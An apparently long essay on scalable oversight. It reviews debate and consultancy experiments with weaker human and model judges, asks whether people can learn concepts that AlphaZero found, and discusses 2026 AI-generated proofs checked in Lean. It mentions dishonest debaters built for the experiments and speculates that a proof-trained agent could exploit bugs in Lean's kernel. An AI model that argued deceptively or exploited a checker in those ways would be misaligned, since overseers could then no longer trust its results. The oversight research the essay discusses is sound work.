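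Heitz recommended testing people at three or more deadlines, but the deadlines also have to be far enough apart. A researcher who tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds would see scores barely change, much like Joel's scores on the engineering reports. The researcher might then conclude that the judges lacked knowledge they needed, even though many could have finished the story with another 20 minutes.

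## Do oversight methods that help with one kind of gap help with another?

Experiments with debate give little support to the idea that a method that helps a rushed judge would help about as much when the judge lacks information, knowledge or skill. Debate has worked best when researchers hid a text from the judge. When the judge could see everything but knew less or reasoned less well than the debaters, debate has often made no difference and has sometimes done harm.

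The chat assistant that Bowman and colleagues tested looks like an exception, since it helped both the rushed readers and the exam-takers who lacked knowledge. But it may have helped the two groups in different ways. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that exam-takers were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the assistant. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them.

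That strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, without anyone catching a mistake. Someone who knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 48 right. If the assistant is right on 60 questions, including 42 of the 70 the person doesn't know, using its answers for those 70 raises the person's score to 72. The advantage over the assistant disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy doesn't explain the readers' success either.

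### Hidden stories and hurried readers

Two studies that used stories from QuALITY allow a rough comparison between a time gap and an information gap. Parrish and colleagues let judges search a story for 90 seconds or five minutes, and written debates didn't help them. Michael and colleagues hid the story completely, and their judges were right after 84% of debates but only 74% of consultancies.

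Most of the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study came from New York University's debate team. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. By then, the debaters had revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

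These judges mainly needed evidence, and in a debate the opponent had good reason to supply it. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy), partly because GPT-4 offered few new quotations.

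The two teams' experiments differed in more than the type of gap, so their results don't establish that debate closes information gaps but not time gaps. Parrish and colleagues' judges read fixed arguments under a time limit and couldn't question anyone. They were compared with judges who had the same story but no arguments. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which is an easier standard to beat.

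Khan and colleagues hid the stories in the same way but used language models as debaters. After debates, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without help. Experiments like this can make consultancy look especially bad if the judge is gullible. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Julian Michael said one AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, such a judge can't score more than 60%, even if it doubts only the ones who are wrong.

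### Nine tasks, four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that hiding a text is an artificial handicap. A researcher can remove it completely by handing over the text. But a superhuman system would probably also be better at mathematics and logic, more creative and more knowledgeable, and sharing its documents wouldn't remove those advantages.

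They also noted that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment seemed to do better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so most of the benefit may have come from the quotations. Software can easily confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but an overseer may have no comparable way to confirm a superhuman system's claims.

Kenton and colleagues therefore tried debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and two possible answers per question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four different models served as judge. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a text that helped to answer the question. In another five, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those five covered exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, and specialist science questions from GPQA. The ninth task used images, and debate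 made no significant difference there.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues considered the two middle judges the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no gap to close when nothing was hidden. Debate helped the middle two slightly or not at all compared with answering alone. It still beat consultancy on these tasks, so it would have looked much more successful in a study that didn't include judges answering alone.

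Part of the difference between the two columns may come from how well the judges did on their own. A judge who hasn't seen the text is often close to guessing and can gain 40 points or more. If the same judge already answers 85% of exam questions correctly, it can gain at most 15 points. But limited room to improve can't explain why debate made two of the judges less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, acting as judge, had chosen wrongly on a task that asked which of two chains of reasoning followed from a set of invented facts and rules. They attributed 11 of the errors to the judge's own logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to use the objection. A judge who reasons badly may therefore not recognise a decisive objection, even though someone who hasn't seen a story can usually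 recognise a decisive quotation from it.

### The same questions with and without an explanation

To separate the effect of the gap from that of the task, a researcher would have to keep the questions, judge and debaters the same and change only what the judge lacks. GPQA comes closest, because Kenton and colleagues used it in two versions. In one, the judge and debaters saw only the question and two answers. In the other, the debaters could also read and quote an expert's explanation of the correct answer, but the judge couldn't see the explanation itself.

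A judge answering alone sees the same thing in both versions, so if debate helps more in the second, the difference must come from what the debaters do with the explanation. Debate clearly helped in the group of tasks that includes the second version, and helped little or not at all in the group that includes the first. However, Kenton and colleagues combined the tasks in each group when they tested for significance. With 128 questions per task, each accuracy has a standard error of up to about four percentage points, so GPQA alone is weaker evidence than the combined groups.

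The explanation also gave the honest debater an advantage. GPQA questions are hard enough that an honest debater might not know why its answer was right. With an expert's explanation, it no longer had to work that out and could quote text that the judge could trust. The dishonest debater had to quote from a text written to show that its answer was wrong. So even a large difference between the versions would mainly show that debate works better when the honest side has something decisive to quote. It wouldn't show that, with equally good debaters, a judge who lacks information is easier to help than one who lacks knowledge.

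Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers had trained the judge models far more to answer questions than to judge arguments. If so, some of debate's poor results reflect the models' inexperience as judges and might improve with practice.

### Objections that a judge can check

Debate sometimes helps with a gap in skill. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, which could see both the problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was right. With three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models, having a critic improved the judge's score on the study's measure by 7 to 16 points. With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

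In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic told it. Reviewers who sampled correct verdicts from one of the unsuccessful pairs found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

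Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, and the critic says it fails when every number is negative. The judge might never have thought of that case but can work through it in a few lines. Factoring a large number is similar, because the factors are hard to find but easy to check. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing.

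Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and we can't tell which condition mattered more because both failed together in the two unsuccessful pairs. In a later account that includes mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say instead that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of capability.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* also has a problem with its measure, macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. A reader pointed out in the comments that two judges who guess at random can get very different scores if one says "right" more often. The researchers agreed that such a difference might explain their results.

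Greater suspicion among judges probably doesn't explain all of the results. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. Judges who had merely become more suspicious would have rejected more right answers too.

Most debate experiments make the judge's job easier by guaranteeing that one of two answers is right. Elasky and Nakasako examined programming problems on which both debaters had proposed wrong solutions. The judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the two models defended their solutions without answering each other. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents and concluded that one of them must be right. Someone overseeing a superhuman system on a new problem would have no guarantee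 that either answer was correct.

The best method may also depend on the size of the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models settle their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. With the weakest judge, the cooperative procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average. With two stronger judges, debate did better by 3.7% and 2.8%, perhaps because those judges could learn something from the conflict. These figures come from a single pair of advising models. Agreement between two models would also be much less reassuring if they shared a mistaken belief.

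### Advice on what to look up

Recchia and colleagues tested people who lacked the relevant knowledge, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, chosen so that the AI system would get exactly three right. They averaged 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the system, but would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time.

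Half of these people first read the system's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did better than the others on questions the system got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. An overseer would value this benefit most, but it is hard to see in average accuracy when the system is usually right.

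In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up. For a question about whether a Lojban sentence meant "cry" or "scream", the list included finding the exact meaning of the two words that differed. People with the lists scored 73% and people without them scored 74%, even though such lists seem like good help for someone who doesn't know where to start.

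The lists themselves may be the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who did their own research without AI help averaged 73%, and the best two scored higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI system was useless, but 20 minutes with a search engine seems to have closed much of this particular gap.

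The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms three true details in an answer may trust its false conclusion more. A judge with five minutes and a story has few chances to build misplaced confidence this way, so a method that works in five minutes might fail when people have more time.

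### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues had people and weaker AI models judge debates on the same questions. Each question had one true and one false statement about a technology, and some people began with false beliefs about it, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, one debater mentioned that Concorde had carried passengers, and the other replied that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. A single fact could settle the question, but the judge had no text to check it against.

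Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen of the 92 judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. After consultancies, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

This is encouraging, but the judges still made many mistakes. Their initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the false statements sounded plausible and about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic. Guessing would have produced 46 right answers out of 92 on average, with a standard deviation of nearly five, so the final score of 53 could be due to chance. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be too. The best evidence for debate here is that many more people corrected a mistake than made a new one.

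The results for models were mixed. When given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall might be due to chance. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models probably had less to gain than the people did, because the relevant facts were likely in their training data.

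Carro and colleagues also tried to imitate mistaken people by telling models to hold false beliefs. Among people who had such beliefs, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in that role fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models to stay in character and also to change their minds if the argument was good enough, so some models may have been staying in character rather than failing to understand the debate.

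Giving models human-like personas, another way of imitating people, made them too accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), models with personas judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. Debate helped the human judges in that study, and beat consultancy by 4% to 10%.

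Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. This would fit Kenton and colleagues' results, in which the weakest judge and the judge equal to the debaters did worse with debate when nothing was hidden from them. But Carro and colleagues' human judges benefited from debate even though they presumably faced the largest gap in the experiment. Since people and models differ in much more than capability, it may be a mistake to place both on one scale from weak to strong.

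In an appendix, Carro and colleagues say that every current experiment, including theirs, must rely on an imperfect stand-in for the oversight of a superhuman system. They chose models by scores on general tests because this captures many differences at once, including persuasiveness. But when a broadly weaker judge goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the judge lacked a fact, reasoned badly or gave in to a confident speaker.

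### What a weaker model shares with a stronger one

Weaker models are appealing as judges because they are cheap and fast. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected more than 75,000 decisions from models and 507 from people. But a weaker model has usually been trained on much of the same text as the stronger one, so it may have simpler versions of the same concepts, while a person facing a far more capable system might lack those concepts entirely.

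In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models often became more accurate than their teachers. This may be because the stronger model has already learned the right concept and needs only enough examples to identify it. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the student can learn the concept without copying them. But a human teacher who lacks the concept may make the same mistake every time, and the student could learn that mistake instead.

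A judge that shares an AI system's concepts may also share its mistakes. Suppose the system gets 20 of 100 two-option questions wrong, and the judge working alone would get 30 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will agree with about 6 of the system's 20 mistakes and has a chance of catching the other 14. If the judge's 30 mistakes include all 20 of the system's, the judge will catch none, despite being just as accurate as in the first case.

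*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap, correcting for chance agreement. Model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. The researchers also found that a stronger model gained more from a weaker teacher when the two knew different things. Kenton and colleagues found that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because the judges preferred arguments from their own family of models.

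A person probably shares fewer of an AI system's mistakes than another model does, which would make people better at noticing some errors, even if they know less. A weaker model can therefore be a misleading stand-in for a human judge, because it may too readily accept an argument that another model would also accept. It can also know too much to show how someone without the relevant knowledge would cope. Before any debate, Carro and colleagues' uninstructed model judges were right about 80% of the time on average, while the people were right less than half the time.

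## Can people come to understand what a machine found first?

A weaker AI model is an imperfect stand-in for a person who lacks a concept. Better evidence would come from real cases in which a machine found an idea before any person did. The first such cases came from board games, and many more have come from mathematics in 2026. Leading experts have understood some of these ideas after days or weeks of study. But AI systems often helped them, and the experts worked in fields where people can determine whether an answer is right.

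### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Before moving, the program explores many possible continuations and picks one. Schut and colleagues paired positions from the continuation it picked with positions from continuations it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

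v · z(picked) ≥ v · z(rejected)

where the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. They preferred lists in which most of the weights were zero, because these describe simpler patterns. Each list is a candidate concept, meaning some feature that is stronger in the positions AlphaZero heads for than in the ones it avoids.

To test whether a candidate was new to chess players, the researchers checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games. To test whether it could be learned, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the candidate only if the weaker version chose the final version's moves more often after this training, in new positions of the same kind.

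Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in a set of these positions. In the second round, they saw what AlphaZero would have played in the same positions, with no explanation in words. In the last round, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Right before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Right afterwards, on new positions |
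|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

The average rose from 24% to 46%, so the grandmasters probably learned something. But each had only 12 or 16 positions per round, and the fourth grandmaster's improvement was one extra position. Nobody practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle.

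Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That claim is broader than their evidence, because they had already discarded every idea that the student program failed to learn. If AlphaZero has ideas that no grandmaster could learn, this filter would probably have removed many of them before the grandmasters saw any.

### What Go players learned

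In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that had not appeared in earlier records of human games, and these new moves tended to be good.

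Since a program did the rating, a player who memorised the openings it rates highest would score well without understanding them. Professionals still lose to the best programs. Years of full-time study have narrowed the gap, but that study would not yet prepare an overseer to judge every move as well as the program does, if the job required it.

An overseer much weaker than an AI may still be able to understand its mistakes once another machine has found them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, was a far weaker player than KataGo but learned to exploit this weakness and beat the program in 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help.

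### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had to guess each concept from examples because it had no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to share them. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

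To try this out, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained the numbers that represented each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word let users control how long the model's answers were, and another made its answers more varied.

In both experiments, a machine learned what people meant. An overseer with a concept gap needs to learn what the machine means, which is harder to demonstrate because nobody can adjust a person's brain directly, as they can a machine's parameters. Knowing the name of a concept can also make people think they understand it when they don't. The physics student knew the name "Conservation of Energy" but put two momentum problems under it.

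### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, was about maps that take several numbers and return just as many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and a second map of the same kind, which turns (u, v) into (u − v², v), undoes the first. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some map of this kind undoes the original.

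On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the AI model Claude Fable did work that led to the map. The paper's computer check is dated the same day as the announcement, and other people also published checks that day.

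Checking a counterexample like this takes only a few steps. Someone works out nine rates of change, combines them into the determinant and confirms that every variable cancels, leaving a single number. They then find two different inputs that give the same output, which proves that nothing can undo the map. A day after the discovery, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

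Explaining why this map works is harder. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found that some simple properties explain which combinations of the variables appear in it, but they couldn't explain the numbers in front of those combinations. A student who checks the map can therefore be certain that the conjecture is false and still have little idea how anyone could have found the counterexample. That certainty would be enough for an overseer who only has to accept or reject the answer.

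### What a proof checker does

Most proofs can't be checked in an afternoon, so mathematicians increasingly rely on proof checkers. The one they use most is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can do this without using the meaning of the symbols, much as a judge could check the argument about functors without knowing what a functor is. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's basic assumptions, whether or not anybody understands why.

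Formal proofs can be very hard for people to read because they leave nothing out. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a step that is very complicated to write in Lean, but so obvious that he hadn't mentioned it when he explained the well-known proof it belongs to in January 2025. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores to run the check.

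People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a short, valid proof of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, shows that a natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean makes it false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

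These mistakes can be hard to spot. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 files, or 13%, don't state the main theorem of the paper, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that they did. A reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have believed that a computer had checked its main result.

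Even finding out what a theorem says can take a long time. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Reading them at one line a minute would take about 93 hours. A mathematician who knows the subject would just need the time, but someone who had never learned group theory could spend much longer comparing the lines with a textbook and still miss a wrong definition.

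The kernel can also contain mistakes. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding them. Lean's developers now recommend checking important proofs with several independent programs, since they are unlikely to all have the same bug. One of these programs comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof.

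*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people rushed to use this program in November, when Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Breitner had supervised Claude's work on the checker and had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But an agent trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts would have a reason to exploit one, so developers should take the risk seriously.

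### Simpler proofs within days

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is perhaps the most encouraging example for human overseers. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero.

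*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts, explains that OpenAI's model found a method whose running time is roughly

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The hypothesis fails because the fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually falls below any fixed c. But the fraction falls very slowly. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still 1/2 when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The method is therefore unlikely to help solve real puzzles, but computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

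*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a similar method on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October. By the 28th, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a new proof that gave up some speed for simplicity. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone wanting to understand the result. Less than four weeks later, Siggy (2026), whose PhD is in physics rather than computer science, outlined the argument for readers of a general blog in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

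Simplifying a proof usually requires understanding more than its individual steps, because you have to know which parts you can leave out. O'Donnell and Kintali took days to simplify a proof that no person had found in the 27 years since Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis. Before October, one might reasonably have guessed that such a proof would depend on ideas far beyond current mathematics.

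But most people who accepted the result had not understood it. Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead, but he had not verified the proof. When Anthropic posted its paper on Hexagon, a new online repository, the entry carried the label "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third expert, Ryan Williams, to verify and study its proof.

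### An expert on someone else's conjecture

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns quantum computers that answer yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits. The chance that such a computer answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads the string. Under the conjecture, at least one bit substantially influences the polynomial's value unless the polynomial is nearly constant.

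An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the remaining polynomial until the unread bits hardly affect the result. For most inputs, it needs to read at most a fixed power of the number of bits the quantum computer read. A quantum computer therefore can't have an exponential advantage on this kind of question unless the input has special structure.

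The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on 6 November. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that PSI's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. One day after the announcement, Blanc, Docter and colleagues published a human explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). They divided the argument into four main steps and connected each to existing work in their field.

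Scott Aaronson, who proposed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on the conjecture. He still saw good reasons to believe the proof, because Lean had certified it and human experts had understood it. Those experts must have received the proof before the public did, since Aaronson had known about it for several weeks.

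Researchers had worked on the conjecture for more than fifteen years, and some had built research programmes around it. The people who explained the proof seem to have learned the missing ideas in weeks at most. It probably helped that the proof used tools related to ones they already knew. A proof that relied on a new branch of mathematics might have taken them much longer to understand.

Blanc and colleagues also used Anthropic's public models while preparing their explanation, so theirs isn't a clean example of a time gap. They might have managed alone but taken longer. An overseer would also have to worry that a related model would repeat the original model's mistakes when explaining its work. Here, Lean provided a check that didn't depend on any model's explanation.

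### The right proof of the wrong theorem

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In late October OpenAI's model produced a proof, and OpenAI asked a committee of five outside experts to examine it. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired the committee.

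In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that they hoped to finish "very soon". In a statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but that it was hard to decide whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

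The theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory and not something else. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction relied on.

A less expert committee might have accepted the weaker theorem, since Lean had certified its proof. To see the problem, the five had to know which other theories could meet OpenAI's conditions. They didn't have to follow every step of the construction, but even with a proof checker, the review needed people who understood the question.

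### When the answer key was wrong

Oversight experiments usually treat the experts' answers as correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found that these answers can be wrong even when the experts wrote the questions themselves. The researchers worked out definite answers to 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, then gave the problems to AI agents. A leading expert would typically need up to a day to solve each one.

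GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of less than three dollars. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of its answers wrong, but on rechecking they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. If they had trusted the answer key, they would have underestimated the model, and developers who used the same key for training would have penalised it for correct answers.

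The physicists could recognise their mistakes once they knew from the disagreement where to look, so they probably lacked skill or care rather than the necessary concepts. They had also set the problems and knew what a correct solution should look like. Chandra and colleagues observe that AI agents haven't yet led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics, despite solving such problems so well. These problems therefore provide little evidence of whether physicists could follow a theory built on ideas that no physicist has had.

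### Believing before understanding

By late November, results were arriving faster than people could study them. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson describes having dinner with colleagues on the 24th while OpenAI and Anthropic kept uploading papers. One of OpenAI's proofs settled how quickly a computer can multiply two large square tables of numbers, called matrices. The usual method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows, and the proof showed that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

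Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had doubted this, but expected that proving any higher figure would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the central open question in computer science. An overseer relying on expert intuition might have rejected the theorem as implausible or assumed that the proof contained a mistake.

Aaronson now presumes that proofs from the two companies are correct unless there is evidence otherwise, but thinks it might take years to understand them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen similarly presumed that OpenAI's proof of a theorem in his own speciality was correct before he had had time to study it. He had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016 and had always meant to return to the stronger one.

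This is reasonable when a proof checker has certified the result and someone has confirmed the statement, but it is riskier without a proof checker. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers in its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a simpler check for everyday work. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads the argument critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as proof because their errors aren't independent.

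Mathematicians have traditionally expected anyone who publishes a paper to understand its argument and take responsibility for it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, warns that people can now obtain AI-generated arguments that they can neither understand nor verify. It treats human understanding as valuable in itself. Such understanding is also useful to an overseer, because someone who understands why a theorem is true can often tell when a slightly different claim is false.

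### Experts with an agreed standard

These examples make it harder to believe that any idea a machine finds first must be beyond people. They fit Deutsch's view that people can learn any explanation, but they don't test it very hard. People had stated all four mathematical problems years before machines solved them, so experts already had the concepts to understand the answers, even if they lacked some of the ideas in the proofs. We also hear most about the results that somebody has managed to explain, and the proofs still waiting for an explanation may be harder to learn.

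The people who learned fastest were also unusually well prepared. Blanc and colleagues had probably spent years learning the methods that let them read the Aaronson–Ambainis proof in weeks. A capable mathematician from another field might need a year or two, and Joel, who needed 300 hours to judge engineering reports, would need much longer. Oversight that depends on finding the few people who know a subject best could work for a handful of important theorems, but it would be difficult to use for thousands of decisions a day.

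Mathematicians also agree about what counts as a proof, and can have a machine check its steps. Chess and Go players can find out who wins. Someone who asks an AI system for strategic advice has no test as dependable as these. They may be able to check its facts and calculations, but they still have to decide which considerations matter and how to weigh them. In ethics, people can share all the relevant concepts and facts and still disagree about the right answer, so there may be no verdict that an overseer could use to test a new moral idea.

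Suppose an AI system advises a government to delay signing a treaty for two years, and its reasons depend on a new concept of political stability. The government's advisers could study the concept for a month and become convinced by it. A mathematician who learned a new idea this way could use it to prove a theorem and check the proof in Lean. The advisers have no similar test, and a false theory that confirmed their existing views might convince them just as well. If the government takes the advice and relations get worse, the advisers still won't know whether signing without the delay would have been better.

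## Is the overseer's real shortage one of time anyway?

Few of the decisions an overseer faces will require understanding a new concept of political stability. An AI system that writes software may produce thousands of changes a month. An experienced programmer could judge nearly any one of them in an afternoon, but nobody has time to give every change that much attention. If this is the usual problem, a time limit in an experiment mostly reproduces the shortage real overseers will face.

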